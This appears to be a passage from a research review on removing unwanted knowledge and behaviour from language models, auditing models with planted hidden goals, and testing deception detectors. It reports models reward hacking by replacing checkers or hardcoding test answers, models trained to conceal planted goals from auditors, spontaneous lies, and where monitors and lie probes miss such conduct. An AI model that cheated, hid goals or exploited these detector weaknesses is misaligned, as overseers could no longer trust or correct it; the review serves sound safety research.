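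Separation also reduced the success rate. At the penalty where modules first appeared, it fell by 11 to 13% in the obstacle games and by under 1% in the key game. Stronger penalties made the modules in the obstacle games fully independent, but the networks then increasingly favoured information about the goal over information about the obstacles. A developer who used these stronger penalties would get a policy that is easier to interpret but gives less weight to hazards.

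The researchers' finding that most resembles an audit did not involve any division into modules. A network trained on the video game Pong formed a single sparse module with strong connections to the opponent's position. The network had learned to rely on this cue because the opponent always follows the ball, but the cue would fail against a different player. When the researchers removed that input and retrained the network, it performed only slightly worse.

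OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies this kind of sparsity on its own. The researchers forced most of a language model's weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then looked for the circuits behind simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow such a circuit connection by connection. The method is meant to produce small, clean units and does not group them, so it helps to explain a behaviour but gives a developer no large part to watch or delete. Keeping the circuits legible in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights was still unsolved.

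### Choosing which part learns what

Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, doesn't wait for jobs to emerge. During training, each example produces a gradient, which tells every weight how to change. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example. In its simplest form, the developer sets aside some weights $\theta_F$ for the unwanted behaviour, leaves the rest as $\theta_R$, and updates them by

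$$\theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta\, m(x)\, \nabla_{\theta_R} L(x), \qquad \theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_F} L(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m(x)$ is 0 if someone has labelled example $x$ as unwanted and 1 otherwise. Both parts help to produce every output, and the mask restricts only what they learn. After training, the developer deletes $\theta_F$.

Labels are rarely complete, which gives gradient routing an advantage over leaving the labelled examples out of training. Cloud and colleagues call this advantage absorption. Once $\theta_F$ contains useful features for a subject, those features also reduce the error on unlabelled examples about it, so the other weights have less error to correct and learn less about the subject. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, and that coordinate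 came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento too.

They also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights by routing 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general educational text, so the neurons were evidently used for general text as well. The effect became selective only after the researchers briefly retrained the model on general text and then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two virology examples. The error was then 0.18 higher than originally on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text.

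In a later, more precise version, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Data Filtering*) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They switched the biology part off for some of the non-biology articles so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. Reaching a given level of general performance took 5 to 6% more computation than ordinary training.

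The researchers then retrained the model on biology to test how thoroughly the knowledge had been removed. It needed 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's knowledge of the subject, the same number as a model that had never been trained on articles about biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with RMU, a standard method that scrambles an already trained model's internal representation of a subject, needed 50 steps.

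A smaller experiment measured how much Spanish a model learned outside the part meant to hold it. The team trained the model on English and Spanish stories, routed the Spanish to its own part, and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the rest of the model learned about as much Spanish as it would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, which is less than 1% as many. Larger models leaked less, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* covers a single removable part, whereas *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) attaches several to a shared core, so that a developer can decide which users get which abilities.

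### Moving knowledge that is already there

These methods require training a model from the start, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, worked with finished mixture-of-experts models of 26 to 35 billion weights. They copied the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text, then trained only the copies on hazardous text and only the originals on general text. The router learned to send each kind of text to the matching experts. To produce a public version, they removed the copies and applied a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

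In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, taking the new experts out of the finished model lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. General knowledge fell from 80.1% to 77.2%, compared with 82.4% in the original model. The stages for another model, Intern-S2, show where the knowledge was:

| State of Intern-S2 | Hazardous biology |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% |
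| New experts trained and in place | 79.4% |
| New experts removed | 64.3% |
| New experts removed, remaining weights cleaned with RMU | 29.6% |
| Remaining weights cleaned, new experts put back | 61.9% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts do hold hazardous knowledge. But the rest of the model still scored 64.3% without them, and the cleaned model scored 61.9% with them, so most of the knowledge was in both the new experts and the rest of the model. Removing the new experts, the step the method is named after, lowered the score by only 15 points, while cleaning lowered it by 35. A developer who assumed the knowledge had moved into the new experts and skipped the cleaning would have released a model that still had most of it.

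The new experts are more useful for absorbing what the model learns later. Jin and colleagues trained the complete Qwen model on another 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and then removed the experts. The hazardous-biology score of the public version rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The same training raised the score of a model cleaned only with RMU from 44.1% to 78.3%. Intern-S2 held up less well, with its score rising from 29.6% to 55.0%. Removing knowledge of cyberattacks from a Gemma model also lowered its score on school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%, though further training restored most of the loss.

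### A habit of cheating

Motives are harder to label than bodies of knowledge, and the nearest test of motives in a language model involves reward hacking, where a model earns reward by cheating on the task. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of new neurons to each layer of a finished model. When an automatic monitor flagged an attempt at the task as cheating, only one set learned from it. The monitor did not affect the reward, so the model had no incentive to cheat in ways the monitor would miss.

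In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its answer and the program that checks it. It could cheat by replacing the checking program, deleting the rule that each number counts once, or changing the problem. The monitor recognised only the replaced program. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the program but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts, and a developer relying on the monitor would have thought it honest. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the researchers removed the assigned neurons and in 1.6% afterwards. Before any of this training, it had cheated in 4.7%. The share of puzzles it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than at the start.

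This doesn't quite show that the assigned neurons captured cheating that the monitor missed. Because the easy trick still worked, the model never took up the others, so there was no undetected cheating to capture. Two other results are more informative. In some of six toy tasks for a much smaller model, undetected cheating continued throughout training, and removing the assigned neurons still reduced cheating more than any alternative the team tried. When the researchers gave the Qwen model programming problems in a format similar to the number puzzle's, it cheated on about 40% of them, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, which it could not have learned from the puzzle. Removing the neurons lowered the rate to 10%, slightly below the starting model's, which suggests that they had learned something broader than one trick.

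In four of five variants that looked less like the training task, however, removing the neurons barely changed the rate of cheating and lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. Ward and colleagues also warn that removal can fail if what the neurons learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating.

### Whether an unwanted goal would stay in its part

Cloud and colleagues also tested something closer to a hidden goal, although in a toy world. They wanted an agent on a five-by-five grid to walk to a diamond rather than a ghost. They could see which one it reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. Ordinary training on rewards produced an agent that avoided ghosts when observed and headed for nearby ones when not. With gradient routing, the observed episodes trained one expert for diamonds and another for ghosts. Switching to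 the diamond expert then gave the desired behaviour on unwatched squares too. Gradient routing with 5% of squares observed did about as well as the other methods with 30%.

The unwanted goal did stay in its assigned expert in that experiment, but the researchers knew what the goal was and had built the expert for it. A developer can't label examples of a goal that nobody suspects. A model with such a goal might also do its work well for most of training, because good work serves the goal for now. Those examples would look like honest work, so they would train all the weights, and the goal could end up in any part of the model. Absorption could still draw it into the assigned part if some of the labelled misbehaviour came from the same goal. That is a real possibility, since cheating on number puzzles carried over to programming, but it didn't carry over in some variants, so absorption is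 not a reliable safeguard. Intern-S2 also raises the concern that a second copy of the goal may remain in the rest of the model.

For behaviours that developers can label, training a separate module is probably the best available way to make the behaviour removable without wrecking the model. The module also helps explain why an incident happened, because an investigator can rerun the same input with the module ablated. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring the module as well, treating strong activity as a sign that the model is using the ability in question. An investigator who wants to know what a model's goal is learns only the label that developers gave the module. The module also can't be used to show that a goal is absent, because it would look normal if the goal had formed elsewhere in the model. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to give a language model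 a goal that the labels don't cover and then check where it ended up, which none of these teams did.

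## Audits of models with planted hidden goals

Researchers plant goals in language models mostly to test auditors, not to see where in the model the goals end up. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a flaw and keeps the flaw secret, and other people or AI agents try to find it. Researchers call such a model a model organism. Because the first group knows what it planted, it can check the auditors' reports for false alarms and missed goals. An ordinary audit has no known answer to check the reports against.

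In most games, the auditor has to identify the hidden goal. Talking to the model may be enough to find it, so a tool's score means little on its own. Researchers therefore compare auditors who have white-box tools, which use the model's activations or weights, with auditors who have only black-box access, meaning they can only send text and read the replies.

### Four teams and one goal

Later auditing games build on one that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the goal of pleasing its reward model, the network that scores answers during training. They planted the goal using documents that described the behaviour, and also trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four human teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

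Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the game. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the goal by inspecting active features. But Marks and colleagues also used techniques that need no access to internals, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model may reveal things in the user's message that it has learned to hide when it writes as the assistant. The game is therefore good evidence that auditors can use feature-level detail to identify a hidden goal, but weaker evidence that they need it to do so.

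The sample is also very small. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with an underlying success rate from about 20% to 99%. People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues also used AI agents, and built 56 models for them to audit. Each is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or scepticism about specific AI regulations. The team planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive replies or by doing this and also penalising confessions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination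 of these methods.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. This rule is generous because a real auditor would also have to investigate the wrong guesses.

| What the agent had | Access to internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | no | 58.0% |
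| Many varied prompts for the user's next message | no | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's reply had to continue | no | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | no | 35.5% |
| Results of an automated test of risky situations | no | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, an auxiliary model wrote the varied prompts and returned all the replies at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

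The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they would predict), activation oracles (which answer questions about activations in words), and two kinds of steering. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that learned from conversations, and with the stronger concealment training they lowered success by about 4 percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

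Individual features sometimes helped in ways that the averages don't show. In the easiest version of the model that is sceptical about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. After seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two text-only tools. For another model, which gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. The agent found the behaviour in nearly every run when it could see user messages that the model generated, because the users in them often claimed to work at Anthropic.

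Across all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. That 29-point difference is larger than the gain from the best tool, and on the hardest type no tool improved on chat by more than about 2 points. An auditor facing a new model doesn't know which type it most resembles.

### From a clue to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can reveal good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. One of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, almost a direct hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than checking whether evidence fits it.

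Some tools made the audits worse. Steering models towards honesty made them claim misalignment they didn't have, and the agents pursued these false leads. Agents also neglected useful tools. They never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

This gap is a practical argument for coarser descriptions. Raw features were so numerous and noisy that the team had to filter them several times before the agents could use them. A summary may therefore be more useful than a complete list of features, provided that it keeps the clue to the hidden goal.

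Later results suggest that a tool's score depends heavily on how well it is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) derived a new honesty direction from better training examples and changed the steering method. On the models that had learned from documents, agents with this tool found 83 to 91% of the behaviours, compared with 42 to 44% without steering and 35 to 39% with the original honesty tool. A single direction is about as coarse as a white-box tool can be, yet this one did far better than the features on those models. Those are the easier models, though, so the result may not hold for the rest.

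*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains language models to report behaviours they have learned. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of the AuditBench audits, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. Sheshadri and colleagues had already reported 58% for a text-only tool, so the margin is less impressive than it looks.

### Asking another model about the activations

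Activation oracles come from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. An oracle is a copy of the audited model, with extra training, that accepts activations as part of its input. The researchers run the suspect model on a prompt and record an activation vector $v$. They then give the oracle a question with a placeholder token in it, and after an early layer they change the oracle's own activation $h$ at that token to

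$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the existing one, so that vectors from different sources all have a usable strength. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

An oracle learns this by training on about a million examples, none of which comes from a model with a planted secret. The examples include questions about the instructions a model has received, yes/no questions about a text, and a task in which the oracle predicts the words that came before or after the recorded activations.

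One test used 20 models that help users guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle gave the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that secretly follow coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret in the study.

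An oracle's answer is a coarse readout that may name the secret but doesn't identify the features involved or show how they lead to the behaviour. Its usefulness also depends on the question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each kind of secret and kept the one that did better on separate prompts. Auditing is harder when the auditor doesn't know what kind of secret to ask about.

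### Features that other models lack

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, search for hidden goals by removing whatever a model has in common with others. They train one large dictionary of features on the activations of four models at once. For a new model, they fit a matrix $D$ that rebuilds its activations $h$ as closely as possible from the shared features $z$, and keep what is left:

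$$r = h - Dz$$

They then train a second sparse autoencoder on $r$ alone. Common features, such as those for the usual phrasing of an assistant's reply, mostly drop out before the search begins.

Wu and Che planted three goals in each of two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features in $r$ by how much more active each was when the model pursued its goal than in control conversations. A feature relevant to the planted goal ranked first in all six runs. For Mistral, the first relevant feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a dictionary shared by two models.

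They then suppressed the six highest-ranked directions while the models wrote. The planted behaviour fell from 100% of the relevant replies to none, and it remained absent from the control replies. This is the clearest success at stopping a planted behaviour in these studies, and it relied on individual features.

It is much weaker as a test of discovery. The researchers already had prompts that brought out the goal every time, and anybody who read the replies would have noticed the mousse. They didn't compare their method with auditors who had only the text. A rank of 9 or 12 also wouldn't matter much to an auditor willing to read the top 20 features. The controls show that suppression didn't introduce the planted behaviour elsewhere, but they don't show that the replies stayed good. Wu and Che say that such interventions can make answers generic. The method would also miss a goal that all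 four reference models share, because the shared dictionary would absorb it and $r$ would never contain it.

The method also found features that nobody had planted. In the unmodified Qwen model, $r$ contained features for emergency powers, media suspension and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing them lowered Qwen's refusal rate on certain political questions from 100% to 64%, and the share of its answers on social issues that emphasised public order from 100% to 42%. A hundred replies on unrelated subjects hardly changed. The finding depends on comparing Qwen with the four other models, and a different set might have shared the same features.

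### When a model's explanation is missing or false

Auditors can also ask a model why it did something. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how reliable such answers were. They trained 720 small models to make yes/no decisions from ten facts, for example whether to buy a car based on facts like its colour and horsepower. Each model's secret rule uses between one and four of the facts. Some models learned to explain the rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

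An auditor saw ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions. This is close to asking why the model decides as it does, because the auditor has to work out which facts affect the model's decisions.

| Extra information for the auditor | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
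| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, only methods that use gradients to estimate each fact's influence on the decision helped, and relevance patching, a refined version of these, helped most. Accuracy rose only about 4 to 5 points compared with having no tool, partly because the auditor also had to guess exact thresholds. Relevance patching helped much more with identifying which facts the rule uses, raising the auditor's score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100 for models without explanations.

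Zhong and colleagues then examined what each tool's scores depend on. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 0.1% for sparse-autoencoder features weighted by gradients. Logit lens scores mostly reflected which fact was being tested, regardless of whether the model used it, and probes have the same limitation.

The coarser description of the model therefore worked better than the more detailed one. The useful scores are for the ten facts in the input and don't identify any part of the network. Such scores suit a rule about ten labelled facts very well, but a hidden goal may depend on something that no single part of the prompt contains. Unlike a real auditor, the auditor in this test also couldn't choose which decisions to see.

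### Do planted goals leave unusual traces?

People who doubt these games point out that researchers usually plant a goal by training a finished model briefly on a great deal of very similar text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how visible this can be. They ran 33 such models and their originals on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and took the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

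$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

The researchers computed this average on text unrelated to the extra training. When they added it to the activations of a model that had learned false facts about baking, and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cakes. This suggests that the extra training also changed the model's activations on text about other subjects.

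An agent that had this information and could send five messages identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without it sent up to 50 messages and identified the subject for 39%. On details, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%. A crude average over unrelated text was evidently enough to reveal the broad topic, but usually not the details.

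Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because if every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. When they removed the average difference, the models got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data hid the subject well enough that no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, although in one model it also weakened the false beliefs. Broad training for chat left little or no readable trace.

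Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour is equally strong. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they altered part of the data in the model's original post-training instead of adding a separate training stage at the end.

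Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average, but in only 10.8% with the realistic method. The researchers also trained new models on the quirky models' answers, which lowered the average to 16.3%. They found so little valid signal from sparse autoencoders that they left them out of the main results. The best results generally required comparison with the original model, which auditors of a released model may not have. Mixing in unrelated data was less effective than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using oracles, it made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

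This looks like a serious problem for the games, but poor training can also hide a quirk. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retested 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's. One of them wrote nothing when asked to explain a decision, because it had learned to answer only yes or no. Across 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues made, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in those that kept more of their general knowledge. Damage from training may therefore make some tools look less effective than they would on an undamaged model.

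Wang and colleagues also trained 163 models with a bias about patients' race, sex or age in medical questions. White-box tools helped agents more than conversation alone on only some of these models. All three tools helped with racial bias, but steering made agents worse at finding age bias. The success rate of agents with only the text correlated closely with how often the model mentioned the bias in its reasoning. Models that stayed closer to the original showed more signs of racial bias and fewer of bias about sex, so making a model more realistic doesn't always make it harder to audit.

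The team advises against routinely mixing in chat data, while Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. They disagree less than it seems, because the medical models had almost no readable trace in their activations before mixing, so there was little to remove. Mixing also changed the style of the models' reasoning. After mixing with one set of chats, 11.1% of their reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% in the original model.

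These results are a reason to distrust any single success rate, particularly for a tool that compares a model with its earlier version. But they don't support lowering every tool's rate by the same amount, because the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, varies with the quirk, the model and the method.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by testing tools on behaviour that models already had. An AI investigator looked for odd replies to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

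Such experiments provide known answers to questions about why something happened. The researchers gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by 15 or less. Some agents could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in free text.

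None of these tools improved the agents' predictions for either of the two models in the main test. Changing the agent made no difference, nor did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

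This result is consistent with the successes in auditing games. An auditor can find a planted secret by looking for concepts that don't belong, such as the idea of a tree in a conversation that never mentions trees. In the randomNum example, however, the cause is visible in the prompt, and listing the concepts the model represents doesn't show which of them affected the output. *Pando* fits this explanation, since the only tools that helped there measure influence on the output.

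It is less clear which of the two a real hidden goal would resemble. If a model thought about its goal constantly, the goal might stand out as a planted secret does. If the goal only made the model act differently under certain conditions, a tool could report the conditions and the action without showing the auditor how they are linked. A simple edit could also expose the causes of the behaviours in this test, whereas auditors most need tools when they can't run such an experiment. The agents could only read activations. Steering and patching might have worked better, but the researchers excluded them because an agent that can intervene can nearly run the experiment it is supposed to predict.

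### The absence of modules

None of these studies tried to find a planted goal through a module description. The successful audits relied on text alone, readouts such as an oracle's answer, single directions, named features, or scores for parts of the input. Wu and Che divide a model's activations into two large parts, but they do so by what other models share. Two features can both be unique to a model without interacting or doing the same job.

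An auditing game could test module descriptions with little change to its rules. Researchers could give one agent a labelled map of a model's neuron communities, give another the same map with the labels shuffled, and compare their success. The map might even help with the tool-to-agent gap, since it would be short enough for an agent to use when deciding where to ask questions.

The goal could still be hard to find on such a map. A planted goal is usually a small change to a finished model, and in the models Zhou and colleagues tracked, even all of post-training barely changed which neurons mattered most.

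## Tests of deception detectors

In the auditing games, an auditor had to work out what a model was hiding. Telling whether a particular answer is a lie should be easier, because it requires only a score for each answer. If a coarse readout is enough for any safety question, it should be enough for this one. Researchers have tested many such detectors since 2025, and the results depend heavily on the kind of lie in the test.

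### What counts as a lie

In most of these tests, a model deceives when it states something it represents as false in order to mislead somebody. Researchers can more or less check whether the model represents the statement as false. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of lies and honest answers, defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. It is much harder to establish that the model intends to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that anyone can label with confidence.

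One scale for deception, borrowed from research on animals, runs from instinct to reasoning about what others believe. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what the other player believes. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Testing this would require varying the situation, for instance by making the listener sceptical, and checking whether the model adapts its behaviour.

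Role-play also makes deception harder to label. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's upright posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

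A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. A test that counts "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore be mislabelling a sincere answer.

Many researchers avoid the problem by ignoring intention and looking for any statement the model believes to be false. This makes examples easier to collect, but it raises the puzzle about role-play again and leaves out deception by omission, which needs no false statement. Others label examples using the model's written reasoning. This works when a model plans its lie in words, but a detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise only the planning.

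### One direction and one score

The most widely retested deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were trained. For one probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the model true statements of scientific fact, each once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the activations on the statement's tokens, except the last five, and trained a classifier to tell the two conditions apart. They trained a second probe on short role-plays in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive.

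Detectors of this kind commonly average over the tokens of an answer. If $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and the answer has $T$ tokens, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w \cdot x_t + b) = w \cdot \bar{x} + b$$

In Llama-3.3-70B, which most of these studies use, $\bar{x}$ has 8,192 dimensions, but the score depends only on its component along $w$. Two answers get the same score if their $\bar{x}$ vectors differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The score does not show which heads or neurons contributed to it or how they interacted.

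Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on lies a model was instructed to tell, then tested them on lies it came up with in response to a situation. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four of their datasets: role-playing, two versions of an insider-trading scenario, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In the trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that gets an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. Chughtai, who worked on the probes, also worked on a later critique arguing that even this case is doubtful as an example of deception, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate character to play.

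### What the probes had learned

Studies of deception detectors usually report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

To find out what the probes respond to, von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted any answer that contradicted the normal assistant's belief as a lie, even if the character would believe it. This definition of lying is debatable, but it suits an auditor who cares about false statements reaching users.

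At first each answer came with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could do well just by recognising the character's prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a further test they set truth against obedience: the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's reply is either "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

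| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Both with the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
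| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The top two rows are Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes. The probe trained on instructions scores fairly well in the first column but worse than chance in the second. Its score of 0.170 in the last column suggests that it does badly in the new test because it labels replies that break an instruction as dishonest, even when they are true.

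The bottom row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They trained it on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and added questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly, so that the obedient answer was false. They designed this training data to separate obedience from truth, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. The 0.976 is more impressive, because nothing in the training data resembled a phrenologist or a wizard. Still, the team expects to have missed other confounders. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for known confounders, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

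### The lies that probes miss

The probes do much worse on spontaneous lies, the kind an auditor is looking for, than on lies the model was instructed to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a detector on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B, but both figures mix the two kinds. When the researchers separated them, the detector caught the instructed lies almost perfectly and could barely tell the spontaneous ones from the truth.

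Liars' Bench holds 72,863 responses from four models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results and adds new ones. On most of the datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions performed close to chance when the threshold was strict enough to flag only 1% of answers to ordinary requests. The hardest dataset contains lies about the model's own knowledge. When asked, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12 on this dataset.

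Even a high score on this dataset would prove little. 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every "I don't know" scores 0.916 without access to activations. A probe trained on the benchmark itself detects these lies, but it may have learned little more than that rule. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were true. On these replies, directions derived from having the model play deceptive and honest characters did no better than random directions could have.

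Something else worked a little better. The team collected 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and took the difference between the average activations:

$$\hat{v} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{knows}} - \bar{h}_{\text{cannot know}}$$

This direction separated lying denials from identically worded honest ones on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. It detects whether a model knows the answer, so it can identify a lie only because the researchers already know that the reply is a denial. A truthful "I know the answer" might well score just as high. The questions behind the lying and honest denials also differ in subject, enough for a text classifier to sort them correctly 95% of the time, though a second dataset with better-matched questions gave similar results.

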